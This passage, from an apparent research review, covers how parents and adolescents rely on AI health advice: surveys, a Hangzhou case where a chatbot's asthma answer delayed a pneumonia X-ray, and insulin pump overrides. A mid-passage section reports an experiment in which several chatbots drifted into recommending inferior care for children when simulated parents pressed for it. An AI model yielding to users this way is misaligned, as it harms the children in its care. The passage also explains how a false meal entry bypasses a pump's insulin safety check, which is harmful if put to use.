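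An experienced doctor has a first answer, so the hospital could measure reliance by recording the doctor's plan before the assistant replies and comparing it with the final orders. A new doctor may have no plan yet. If he describes a wheezing baby and the assistant retrieves the asthma pathway when the baby has bronchiolitis (a viral infection of the small airways), he could follow every step correctly and still give the wrong treatment. Neither an override log nor the comparison of plans would reveal the error, because he followed the advice and had no correct plan to abandon.

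An assistant that only answers questions also can't help a doctor who doesn't think to ask one. To find those cases, the hospital would have to look at children whose doctors never opened the tool, work out what advice the tool would have given, and compare that with the care the children received.

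## When do caregivers follow AI advice over a clinician's?

Parents seem most likely to follow AI advice over a clinician's when the AI advice matches what they already believe. The evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from one well-described case, some simulated conversations, and experiments in which people rated advice without acting on it. Researchers have often asked parents whether they trust AI, but have seldom observed what parents do with its advice when a child is ill.

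Whether caregivers follow AI advice over a clinician's also depends on when the AI is used. A parent may ask a chatbot before deciding whether to seek care, when no clinician has given advice yet. A parent may bring the chatbot's answer to the appointment. Or the clinician may use an AI, follow or reject its advice, and tell the parent.

### Asking a chatbot first

Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) found that a quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Parents probably use AI for health more than other adults do. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) describes a Harris Poll of 2,057 adults in which 83% of people with children under 18 used AI for medical information, compared with 52% of everyone else. Age probably explains some of that gap, because younger adults use AI more and are more likely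 to have young children. The poll doesn't single out children's illnesses. One of the parents' most common uses was looking up symptoms "they were experiencing", which suggests that many were asking about themselves.

*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 parents by Lurie Children's, a hospital in Chicago, found that about 81% had used AI to help with parenting. Health or medical information was the most common use, at 53%. About 31% had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of those, or about 9% of all the parents, had done so on a health question. This doesn't show how often parents follow AI advice over a clinician's, and nobody checked whether the parent or the AI was right. Half the parents said they always double-check AI advice, but fewer may actually do so.

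In interviews for *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached* (2026), parents said they consulted a chatbot before contacting a professional when a child fell ill or had an unfamiliar symptom. They asked about fever, vomiting, coughs, stool colour and care of a newborn's umbilical cord. They valued the chatbot partly because it helped them organise their worries when they felt overloaded.

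The figures on what people do after consulting AI cover adults in general, not caregivers specifically. In an early 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 41% of people who used AI for health information said they had wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Medical Economics (2026), which reports that figure, adds that a substantial share never followed up with a clinician. But 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for turning to AI was having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. In a Gallup poll reported by PhillyVoice, 14% of people who used AI for health advice said they couldn't afford a doctor's visit. For parents who can't see a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or a guess.

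Evidence on behaviour is limited. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey paper from Saudi Arabia, cites a study in two German emergency departments in which patients with a symptom-checker app postponed visits to a doctor more often than patients without it. The number of postponed visits, like the number of overrides, doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

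### Do parents trust ChatGPT more than experts?

The claim that caregivers follow AI advice over a clinician's comes from an experiment at the University of Kansas. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) first asked 116 parents what they intended to do about children's medication, sleep and diet. The parents then rated text written either by an expert or by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. They gave both kinds of text similar ratings for morality, trustworthiness, expertise, accuracy and how far they would rely on it. Any differences favoured ChatGPT. Reading ChatGPT's text could also change what parents intended to do.

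Lynch (2024) went further in the university's press release, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, writing that parents "trust AI more than health care professionals when the author is unknown". Parents who don't know who wrote a text are judging the writing, not choosing between a chatbot and a doctor. An expert had also supervised what ChatGPT produced, so the parents who trusted it may have been right to. And what parents say they intend to do in a questionnaire about sleep or diet is a weak guide to what they would do with a wheezing toddler at night.

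Leslie-Miller and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion, that parents will believe fluent health text from a chatbot, so someone competent should check it before parents read it. Their results support this, but a parent who asks ChatGPT a question at home gets no such check.

Parents' trust in AI is moderate when they know they are judging AI. *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 caregivers and 102 staff at a children's hospital in Fujian, China, mainly about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On a scale from 1 to 4, caregivers averaged 2.81 for trust in AI's involvement in medical decisions and staff averaged 2.49. Caregivers did not rate the chatbots' information as more accurate than staff did, but fewer of them picked misdiagnosis as a drawback (57%,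 compared with 80% of staff), perhaps because staff had seen more misdiagnoses. Even so, 83% of caregivers said AI couldn't replace children's doctors and nurses.

In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (2025), a study of families managing children's rheumatic diseases, parents and young patients doubted that ChatGPT was accurate enough for complicated medical questions.

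The content of health advice may affect trust more than its source. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports on an online experiment in which 1,502 American adults judged health advice for fictional patients, including one with chest pain. They trusted a nurse more than an AI, and calling the AI a specialised health tool didn't make them trust it more than ChatGPT. But their trust depended most on whether the advice matched what they expected. None of the scenarios involved a child. If parents react the same way, a mother may be more inclined to trust a chatbot that confirms her own theory than a doctor who contradicts it, even if she generally trusts doctors more.

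### A declined chest X-ray in Hangzhou

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported one such case, from Hangzhou in eastern China, in a local newspaper on 24 August. The headline translates roughly as *Mother refuses tests on AI's judgement*.

A three-year-old boy with asthma had started coughing again, sounded phlegmy and kept waking at night. His mother thought it was the same problem as before, and typed "allergy", "asthma", "cough" and "night-time cough and wheeze" into a chatbot. Within seconds it answered that he was having an acute asthma attack. It suggested asthma drugs and nebulised medicine (breathed in as a mist), and said she could keep watching him once the symptoms eased.

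She took him to a children's clinic to collect the nebuliser medicine and read out the list from her phone. The doctor, Li Lan, listened to his chest and heard wet crackles, a sign of pneumonia. She recommended a chest X-ray. The mother replied that his attacks were always like this and that too many X-rays were bad for children. Li could not persuade her, so she prescribed two days of medicine and told her to come back at once if anything changed.

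Two days later the boy had a fever and was struggling to breathe, and his mother rushed him back at night. A CT scan showed large areas of inflammation in both lungs. He had pneumonia from metapneumovirus, a common respiratory virus, along with a bacterial infection, and the hospital admitted him.

The mother and the chatbot started with the same wrong answer, so this case would not count toward either reliance rate. She still over-relied on the AI, because the crackles Li told her about were evidence for the right answer.

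Li's account shows that a parent can hold on to a chatbot's answer after a doctor has examined the child and disagreed. It can't show how often this happens, because a doctor remembers the families for whom it went badly and may never hear about a child for whom the chatbot was right. It also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the mother to refuse the X-ray. She believed her son had asthma before she typed anything, and her arguments in the reported conversation were his past attacks and the radiation, so she might have refused without using the chatbot.

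The delay's effect on the boy's illness is also uncertain. Li thinks he would have been less ill if his mother had listened, which is plausible. But the bacterial infection might have begun after the first visit, and there is no standard drug against metapneumovirus. The article doesn't include the mother's version, name the chatbot or print the whole exchange.

#### A reasonable answer to an incomplete question

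The chatbot's guess may have been reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 children with known asthma have a new cough at night, and that 90 are having an asthma attack and 10 have pneumonia. Asthma is then the best answer to what the mother typed. Suppose also that a doctor would hear crackles in 7 of the 10 children with pneumonia and in 9 of the 90 with asthma. Of the 16 children with crackles, 7 have pneumonia, so hearing crackles raises the chance of pneumonia from 10% to 44%, which is easily enough to justify an X-ray. The mother's mistake was to assume the chatbot's answer still held after the doctor had found something new.

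Li describes a loop that makes this mistake more likely. Parents who have already decided what is wrong tend to mention only the symptoms that fit, and the chatbot tends to agree because it relies on what they report. They then arrive at the clinic more certain and resist tests. This mother had even typed in the diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect when simulated clinicians shared their own reasoning with a language model.

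Parents give doctors a selective account too, as Li points out. A doctor can at least listen to the child's chest.

### Does a chatbot give in to a parent?

A chatbot can also confirm a parent's view by backing down when the parent objects, even when it has all the facts and gave good advice at first. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested for it in October 2026 with 450 written cases, 150 about children and the rest about older adults and animals.

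One language model played the parent and another judged the advice, so no real caregivers took part. Each case came from clinical guidance and had a recommended action and an inferior one. In one case, a nine-year-old boy has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a mild tic. The guideline supports starting a stimulant and monitoring the tic, while the inferior option is to avoid stimulants solely because of the tic.

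In some conversations the simulated parent asked a neutral question and followed up without stating a preference. In others, with the same medical facts, the parent kept asking for the inferior option. Each conversation ran for up to five replies, stopping early if the judge considered a reply inappropriate.

The table shows results for children. The last two columns cover only cases where the model's first reply to the neutral question was appropriate.

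| Model | First reply appropriate, neutral parent | First reply appropriate, parent wants inferior care | Advice became inappropriate, neutral parent | Advice became inappropriate, parent wants inferior care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | 93.3% | 7.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.7% | 91.3% | 5.1% | 33.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 9.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.7% | 89.3% | 19.7% | 35.4% |
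| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 26.2% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 66.0% | 61.3% | 36.4% | 74.7% |

The parent's preference had little effect on the first reply, but it had a large effect over the rest of the conversation for every model except Kimi K2.5, whose increase could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, eventually offered acid-suppressing medicine for an infant's ordinary spit-up, while still listing the medical objections to it.

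Kimi K2.5 gave inappropriate advice in a third of the neutral conversations, where no one was asking for it, so simply continuing to chat carries a risk. To separate this risk from the effect of asking for the inferior option, Mishra and colleagues also gave every model the same conversation up to a certain point and compared the next reply. In the children's cases, replies recommended or allowed the inferior option 13 to 29 percentage points more often when the parent had been asking for it.

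The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because people marked the conversations differently from the automatic judge. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations, half of them about children. In the 30 with a parent who wanted inferior care, they found inappropriate advice in 14 and 13, and the judge had found it in 14. But each trainee also found it in 8 of the 30 neutral conversations, all of which the judge had passed. That reduces the gap from 47 percentage points to 20 by one trainee's count and 17 by the other's, and a sample this small can't rule out a gap of zero. (The researchers had picked neutral conversations that the judge considered faultless, so the trainees could only add faults to that side.)

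The experiment supports only part of Li's loop. Its models always had the full facts of the case, so it did not test what happens when parents leave symptoms out. The mother in Hangzhou also seems to have accepted the first answer, while the models mostly changed their advice later on. Her case therefore looks more like a result of incomplete information than of sycophancy. The experiment would apply more directly if she had told the AI that the doctor wanted an X-ray but she would rather avoid the radiation, and then kept arguing.

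It also can't show how often real parents do that. The simulated parents never gave up, whereas a real parent might accept the first sensible answer or stop reading as soon as the chatbot agreed. Most of these cases concern guideline decisions about treatment, feeding or follow-up, not whether a child needs an ambulance.

To reduce inappropriate advice in the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to put the patient's care first while acknowledging what the parent wants. When the simulated parent preferred inferior care and also used a style such as emotional pressure, the instruction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate advice from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%.

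### Bringing the answer to the appointment

Most parents who show a doctor a chatbot's answer probably don't intend to challenge the doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), most of the patients interviewed felt that using AI had strengthened their trust in their doctor, or at least hadn't harmed it. One had blamed a persistent stomach pain on a virus in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave recent meals as the more likely cause, and the patient accepted the diagnosis more readily because the two agreed. Others used AI after a short appointment to understand what the doctor had said.

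The same benefits seem likely for families, although these patients were not parents asking about a child. A father who has read a plain explanation of bronchiolitis can use his ten minutes with the paediatrician to ask how to tell when his baby is working too hard to breathe. Agreement between the doctor and the chatbot is less reassuring if he gave both the same incomplete account.

AI advice can also bring people to hospital sooner. Yu and colleagues describe a 32-year-old man who came to an emergency department after midnight because one hand was numb and an AI had warned him of a stroke. He insisted on an MRI scan, also on the AI's advice. The doctor, Lu Xiao, eventually persuaded him to have a CT scan, the usual first test, which showed no stroke. The article presents this as another cautionary tale, and Lu complains of the extra time he now spends explaining why he disagrees with an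 AI. But although the AI was wrong about the scan, it was right about the urgency, because sudden numbness on one side is a good reason to go to hospital quickly. A parent given similar advice could take the child to hospital quickly and let the doctor choose the test.

A doctor can correct AI advice only if the parent mentions it. In the Saudi survey, which covered health consumers in general, most respondents preferred not to tell their doctor what an AI had recommended. In Le Bonheur's *AI and Parenting*, Dr Yaun, a paediatrician at that American children's hospital, encourages parents to say openly that they have looked something up and have a concern. That seems sensible, since a parent who doesn't mention the chatbot's advice may go home with two plans and follow the one they prefer.

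### When the clinician is the one using AI

Parents are fairly comfortable with AI helping in their child's care, provided a doctor stays in charge. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence assisted care for children with a respiratory complaint* reports a survey of 254 of the 279 caregivers whom researchers approached in a paediatric emergency department. The questionnaire described AI as "specialized computer programs" that help with decisions about a child's care. About 88% were comfortable with AI helping to decide whether their child needed a blood test, 85% with it interpreting a chest X-ray, and 79% with it helping to decide whether the child should stay in hospital. Almost all (93.5%) wanted to know if staff were using it.

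Parents whose children were being admitted were less uncomfortable with AI than those whose children were going home. The survey doesn't explain why. Parents of admitted children may have welcomed any extra help, or felt safer because doctors and nurses would be watching the child anyway.

Parents can support the use of AI in medicine and still worry about it. During their fracture study in Leipzig, Deffaa and colleagues also collected questionnaires from 650 families. About 82% had a positive attitude to AI as a support for clinicians, and 64% thought it could improve their children's care, yet 61% reported feeling anxious about AI in medicine. Parents of chronically ill children interviewed for *Between Hope and Skepticism* (2026) welcomed AI for reminders and symptom alerts but wanted a doctor to make the serious decisions. One mother said she could not "trust a machine to make decisions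 that could affect their life".

Nearly all parents want to be told when a doctor uses AI, but knowing may affect how they see the doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people read about a consultation and rated the doctor. In some, people trusted a doctor who used AI about as much as one who didn't. In others, they thought the doctor who used AI was less competent, less caring or less trustworthy. According to the paper, people who doubt a recommendation may delay treatment or look for a second opinion. Parents could well get that opinion from a chatbot.

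The surveys of parents covered AI that helps the doctor, not AI that the doctor has overruled. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* surveyed 229 adult patients at a single centre about whose diagnosis should count in their own care if a doctor and an AI disagreed. About 67% chose the doctor's, 2.6% chose the AI's, and most of the rest were undecided.

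This apparently overwhelming support for doctors came in response to an abstract question. The patients had no diagnosis of their own in mind, no reason to dislike the doctor's plan and no sick child beside them. The mother in Hangzhou might have given the same answer if she had been asked the week before.

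## How do adolescents use AI health advice and insulin-dosing algorithms?

A growing number of adolescents ask chatbots for help with their feelings, and most of them tell nobody. Researchers have counted how many ask, but the counts don't show how many follow the advice or whether it was right. Researchers can observe more closely how adolescents use an algorithm in type 1 diabetes, because automated insulin pumps make dosing decisions all day and adolescents can override them at any time.

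### Asking a chatbot about feelings

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and their colleagues ran two national surveys of people aged 12 to 21 in 2025. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) asked whether respondents had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in November 2025, adding "stressed" to the list.

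| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Had asked AI for this kind of advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Of those aged 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Of those aged 12 to 17 (calculated from the rows above) | About 8% | About 16% |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

Most of the increase seems to have come from under-18s, whose share roughly doubled in nine months. The increase was in occasional use, since the proportion of all respondents asking at least once a month hardly changed, from about 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second.

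Some of the growth may not be real, because more people have felt stressed than have felt sad, angry or nervous enough to ask for help, and because the researchers drew the first sample from two survey panels but the second from only one. Minors may also have underreported their use, because the researchers recruited them through a parent or another adult in the household, and they may not have wanted that adult to see what they had been asking.

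Neither survey covered physical symptoms. *Youth Perspectives on Generative AI and Its Use in Health Care* reports that 77.2% of young Americans used generative AI but none mentioned using it for a health concern of their own, which it interprets as a sign that self-diagnosis is not a main use at present. That seems too strong, because the same reasoning would imply that nobody asks chatbots about their mental health either. Adolescents may well ask chatbots about physical symptoms such as a rash, but these figures can't show how many do.

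### Do adolescents notice bad advice, or check it?

These surveys measure whether adolescents use AI advice, not how much they rely on it. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam would give the same answer as one who stops taking an antidepressant because a chatbot suggested it. The helpfulness ratings don't distinguish between the two either. McBain and colleagues point out that young people may rate the advice highly because chatbots tend to flatter and agree with them.

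There is little evidence on whether adolescents can tell when health advice is wrong. WHYY's *How does AI affect child development* reports on a review by experts at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and says that teenagers may struggle to recognise AI misinformation. This concern is reasonable, but it does not come from testing teenagers. Robert Grundmeier, a paediatrician on the team, says the field still needs "organized and rigorous research".

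In the November survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. About 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These figures are the closest thing to a measure of whether users checked the advice, but users could tell a friend without checking it, and those who told no one might still have compared it with a reliable website.

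Among young people who had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% of young people overall. Some therefore use a chatbot in addition to seeing a doctor.

Adolescents describe themselves as careful with AI health advice. Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adolescents’ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, held focus groups in Germany with 58 people aged 8 to 17. All age groups wanted a health professional to verify any diagnosis from an AI. One older adolescent would take an app's finding to a hospital doctor to check whether it was true. However, the groups were imagining an app that monitors health, which isn't the same as asking a chatbot about a bad day. The moderators were also physicians, which may have made participants reluctant to say they wouldn't see one.

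### What an automated insulin system does

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take glucose, a sugar, out of the blood. Too little insulin raises blood glucose and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause confusion or a seizure.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has a hybrid closed-loop system, which consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that links them. It works in a cycle:

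1. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. The algorithm combines the new reading with earlier ones and with the insulin still working in her body.
3. The pump raises, lowers or pauses its steady background flow of insulin. Some systems also give correction doses when glucose is high.
4. Before she eats, she enters the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, and the pump calculates a dose for her to confirm.

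Hybrid closed-loop systems are called "hybrid" because the user still has to program insulin for meals, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review of the technology.

An insulin pump run by an algorithm changes the dose without the user's approval, so an adolescent has to notice afterwards if something is wrong, whereas a radiologist sees an AI tool's mark on an X-ray and then decides what to do about it. If the thin tube under the skin comes loose, the pump keeps recording insulin that never reaches the body. *Use of a decision support tool and quick start onboarding tool*, a New Zealand study of 53 people aged 7 to 80, includes one case of ketoacidosis that began with a failure of this kind.

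Leaving the algorithm alone is still usually the better choice. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports a 12-week randomised trial in children, adolescents and adults. People using a hybrid closed-loop system spent 10.8 percentage points more time in the target glucose range, or about two and a half hours more a day, than people using a sensor and an ordinary pump.

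#### Control rules and learned models

Most of these pumps run on control rules that engineers designed, not on a model that learned from other patients' records. The CamAPS systems use model predictive control. Their software uses equations to predict how insulin and food will change a person's glucose, then chooses the insulin delivery that should keep glucose closest to the target. Medtronic's MiniMed pumps mainly use proportional–integral–derivative control, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

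A system with fixed rules can still tune itself to its user, so its doses can change. Learned or adaptive methods are more evident in software that recommends pump settings or meal doses for a person to approve.

### Where a teenager can override it

The girl has several ways to overrule her pump, and each can be sensible or dangerous.

| Override | When it could be right | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
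| Taking an extra dose | She forgot to enter lunch, and her glucose is climbing | Her dose and the pump's correction act together |
| Entering a meal she isn't eating | She has good reason to think she needs more insulin than the pump is giving | The algorithm now works from false information |
| Leaving automatic mode | The sensor is giving false readings | Nothing adjusts her background insulin overnight |
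| Skipping the meal dose | She feels sick and may not finish the meal | Her glucose rises before the pump can catch up |

The false meal is the least obvious of these. Suppose an adolescent's glucose is 250 mg/dL, well above the usual target range of 70 to 180, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The pump has already given two units that have yet to act, which will bring her down to 170. Impatient, she enters 30 grams of carbohydrate for a snack that doesn't exist. At one unit for every 10 grams, the pump gives her three more units, enough to take her down to 50, which is dangerously low. If she had asked for a correction dose instead, the pump would normally have subtracted the insulin still acting. Dose calculators don't usually do this for meals, so the false entry bypasses the safety check. The pump can pause background insulin as her glucose falls, but it can't remove insulin it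 has already delivered.

Some systems offer a safer way to do the same thing. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* draws on a trial in 24 people aged 13 to 19 whose long-term glucose had been above target. Their system, CamAPS HX, needed no meal entries. Users could make insulin delivery more intense with "Boost" or less intense with "Ease Off", but the investigators told participants not to use either function routinely.

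Skipping a mealtime insulin dose is therefore over-reliance with a hybrid pump, but normal use with a fully closed loop. A teenager who changes systems, or hears how a friend uses theirs, could easily use one system in the way that suits the other.

#### How often do they do it?

It is hard to measure how often adolescents override their pumps and what happens to their glucose when they do, partly because of limits in the records. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* followed 48 people aged 10 to 16 for four years after diagnosis and tracked their meal doses and the carbohydrate they entered each day. Records like these contain only what users typed, so an invented snack can't be distinguished from one they ate.

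Time outside automatic mode also may not reflect a decision to override the algorithm. The New Zealand participants, whose average age was 24, spent 78.5% of their time in automatic mode during one two-week period and left it 0.8 times a week. But their sensors were active only 88.1% of the time, and the algorithm can't run for long without readings. Missing sensor data could therefore account for more than half of the time outside automatic mode.

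The evidence is better on careless meal entries, which matter less than many families have learned to expect. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* reports a randomised crossover trial with 46 participants aged 12 to 20 in Switzerland. They counted carbohydrates for three months and picked from a few individually set meal sizes for another three. Their glucose was in range 70.7% of the time when counting and 69.9% when picking a size. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, or about nine minutes a day, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2.4 points.

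The algorithm can evidently compensate for rough entries. But the participants were still announcing real meals, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a teenager skips an entry or invents one.

### The 2020 trial of AI insulin advice

The best-known trial of AI advice in young people's diabetes care concerned insulin pump settings, such as how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin should cover. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) tested DreaMed Advisor Pro, which analyses glucose, insulin and meal data and recommends new settings. The participants were pump users aged 10 to 21. Every three weeks for six months, half received adjustments guided by the program and half received them from physicians at specialist centres.

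Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) reports that, among 108 participants, those in the program's group spent 50.2% of the time in the target range, compared with 51.6% for those in the physicians' group. The gap, about 20 minutes a day, was small enough for the researchers to conclude that the program was no worse than the specialists. The physicians' group had three severe events and the program's group had none, but three events divided at random between two equal groups would all fall in the same group one time in four.

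The maker's role calls for some caution. *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), an announcement by the NextDREAM Consortium, states that a charity funded the trial through DreaMed Diabetes, the company that makes the program. It also highlights a significant fall in HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over about three months) in the program's group only. The falls in the two groups were 0.32 and 0.19 percentage points, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals, so this is not evidence that the program did better. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a later review, notes that the researchers did not fully disclose how the algorithm works.

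Neither Healio's report nor the consortium's announcement gives a figure for how often clinicians changed the program's advice, although the announcement does mention that 85% of the physicians who used the program wanted to keep it. In the product as cleared by FDA, clinicians review each recommendation and approve or modify it, according to Innolitics. If they corrected many recommendations during the trial, the result is due to them as much as to the program.

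Even a precise override rate would be hard to interpret, because specialists disagree about insulin dosing. In a 2018 comparison, Nimri, Dassau and colleagues gave 26 physicians the records of the same 15 patients, whose average age was 16, and asked how they would change the pump settings. Pairs of physicians fully agreed on whether to raise, lower or keep a setting in only 41% to 45.5% of comparisons. The insulin-dosing program agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. A clinician who changed half of the program's recommendations might therefore disagree with it no more than with another clinician.

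#### Later results

The program was less effective in ordinary care. Muthuvel, Tellez and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Enhances Engagement and Integration with Home Diabetes Care*, used it with patients aged 7 to 24 at Cincinnati Children's Hospital and found no change in glucose control over time. Families mostly liked it, but clinicians had more mixed views on its complexity and on whether they agreed with its insulin recommendations. Families also had trouble uploading data from home, which limited how often the program could give advice, so clinicians' overrides alone can't explain the lack of improvement.

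Researchers also planned *The Advisor Pro Direct Study*, in which patients would receive the program's recommendations without a physician's review. The trial could have shown what that review adds, but the lead sponsor, Rabin Medical Center, has terminated it, according to a copy of the registry entry.

In the New Zealand study, where only some of the patients were children, doctors accepted 89.2% of the algorithm's recommended carbohydrate ratios in the first phase and 98.6% in the second. Acceptance probably rose more because engineers had revised the algorithm between phases, after the doctors explained why they had rejected some of its advice, than because the doctors had come to trust it. The study's rules also allowed doctors to reject a setting only if they thought it would raise the risk of low glucose, so they may have accepted settings they would not have chosen themselves. Participants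 spent less time with low glucose in the second phase (1.4%, down from 2.1%), but they had also switched to a newer pump and sensor.

Patients can be less willing than doctors to follow AI advice. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which adults accepted 78.7% of the meal doses from an adaptive AI calculator and 93.5% of those from a standard one. When they changed the AI's doses, they tended to lower them, and their glucose control was no better than with the standard calculator. Perhaps they missed the benefit because they distrusted the AI, or perhaps they were right to lower the doses. Nobody has shown that adolescents would behave the same way.

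Fear of low glucose may also explain why clinics are slow to adopt the settings that Medtronic recommends for one of its automated insulin pumps. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, children and young adults who switched to those settings spent more time in the target glucose range, and none had a severe low-glucose episode. But the study was not a randomised trial, and clinicians may have switched the patients they considered safest. If the settings do suit most patients, clinicians who don't use them are under-relying on good advice.

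### Who should decide when the doctor and the AI differ?

In the German focus groups, adolescents of all ages wanted clinicians to keep the final say when a doctor and an AI disagree. Younger adolescents generally trusted the doctor more, while some older ones leaned towards the AI if doubts remained. To settle a disagreement, they preferred a third opinion or another test, which is better than always siding with the doctor or the AI.

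For *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Thai, Tsiandoulas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 patients aged 10 to 17 at a Toronto children's hospital, using a story about a boy whose doctor consults an AI. A 15-year-old thought the AI "should be more of a double checker". Participants focused on the doctor even when the AI had made the mistake, because they thought it was the doctor's job to use the AI responsibly. Several scorned a doctor who followed the AI without examining the patient, and an 11-year-old called such a doctor "lazy". The interviews ended in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so opinions may have shifted since.

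Adolescents may trust research data less than their parents do. Gunlicks-Stoessel, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescent, parent, and provider attitudes*, showed focus groups a program that recommends talking therapy, an antidepressant or both for a young person with depression. Parents and therapists trusted it because it was based on research data. The nine adolescents, aged 13 to 16, trusted a doctor's experience more, and one said a doctor's agreement would make the recommendation better. These adolescents might therefore be especially unlikely to question wrong advice from such a program if a doctor endorsed it.

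This evidence comes from small groups discussing imagined situations in which a doctor is there to disagree with the AI. A teenager using an insulin pump at a friend's house rarely has a doctor there.

### Who performs the override?

As children grow, they gradually take over from their parents the decision to override an insulin pump. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* lists one automated system approved for children from the age of one, and at that age a parent makes every override. A nine-year-old might ring home from school before taking an extra dose. At 13 she may enter her own meals while her father follows her glucose on his phone, and by 17 she may do everything herself. Clinicians see little of this. Muthuvel and colleagues note that appointments come every three months and that families interpret the data by themselves for 44 weeks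 of the year.

The years when parents and adolescents manage diabetes together are probably the most confusing. If a girl's glucose is high after school, she might take an extra dose just before her father texts to tell her to take one. If she then does as he says, she gets two extra doses. The pump's log would show two overrides by one user, but not that two people had each made a reasonable decision.

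There is no agreed age for handing control to the child. Reinhart and colleagues found that each age group considered its own age the right one for consenting to AI in health care. Participants accepted that parents need some access to a child's data, and those of all ages wanted serious findings to reach someone who could help. One child pointed out that an illness kept secret can get worse. But adolescents worried about being watched. One imagined an app detecting nicotine from a stranger's smoke and reporting it to their parents. The adolescents in the depression study also didn't want their parents to see their questionnaire answers.

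This wish for privacy could affect the data that an algorithm receives. A boy who knows that his mother reads his pump history may not record a chocolate bar, and the pump will then give him no insulin for it. He is hiding the chocolate from his mother, not acting on distrust of the algorithm, so a better algorithm wouldn't necessarily change what he does.

Parents can see on their phones that their child's glucose is falling and call, but they usually can't read the child's conversations with a chatbot. Many adolescents tell nobody what they ask a chatbot about their mood, so they are the only ones who can reject its advice.

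## What reduces over-reliance without causing wrong overrides?

Any remedy that makes clinicians more suspicious of AI will probably reduce over-reliance, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of cases with wrong advice, *g* the gain in accuracy on those cases, and *l* the loss in accuracy on the rest. Then

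$$\text{change in overall accuracy} = e \times g - (1-e) \times l$$

Suppose a warning label on fracture software makes doctors 20 percentage points more accurate when the software is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right.

| How often the software is wrong | Change in doctors' overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 points |
| 20% | 0 |
| 5% | −3.75 points |

Experimenters often make half the advice wrong, so a label like this could succeed in an experiment and then make care worse in a hospital like Leipzig's, where the software was wrong about 5% of the time. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary heart scans to avoid sending home one child with a failing heart.

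Children's hospitals have tried cutting low-value alerts. The main experiments on the other remedies come from outside paediatrics.

### Asking for the doctor's answer first

A doctor who records her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, but she may become attached to her answer and dismiss a good correction.

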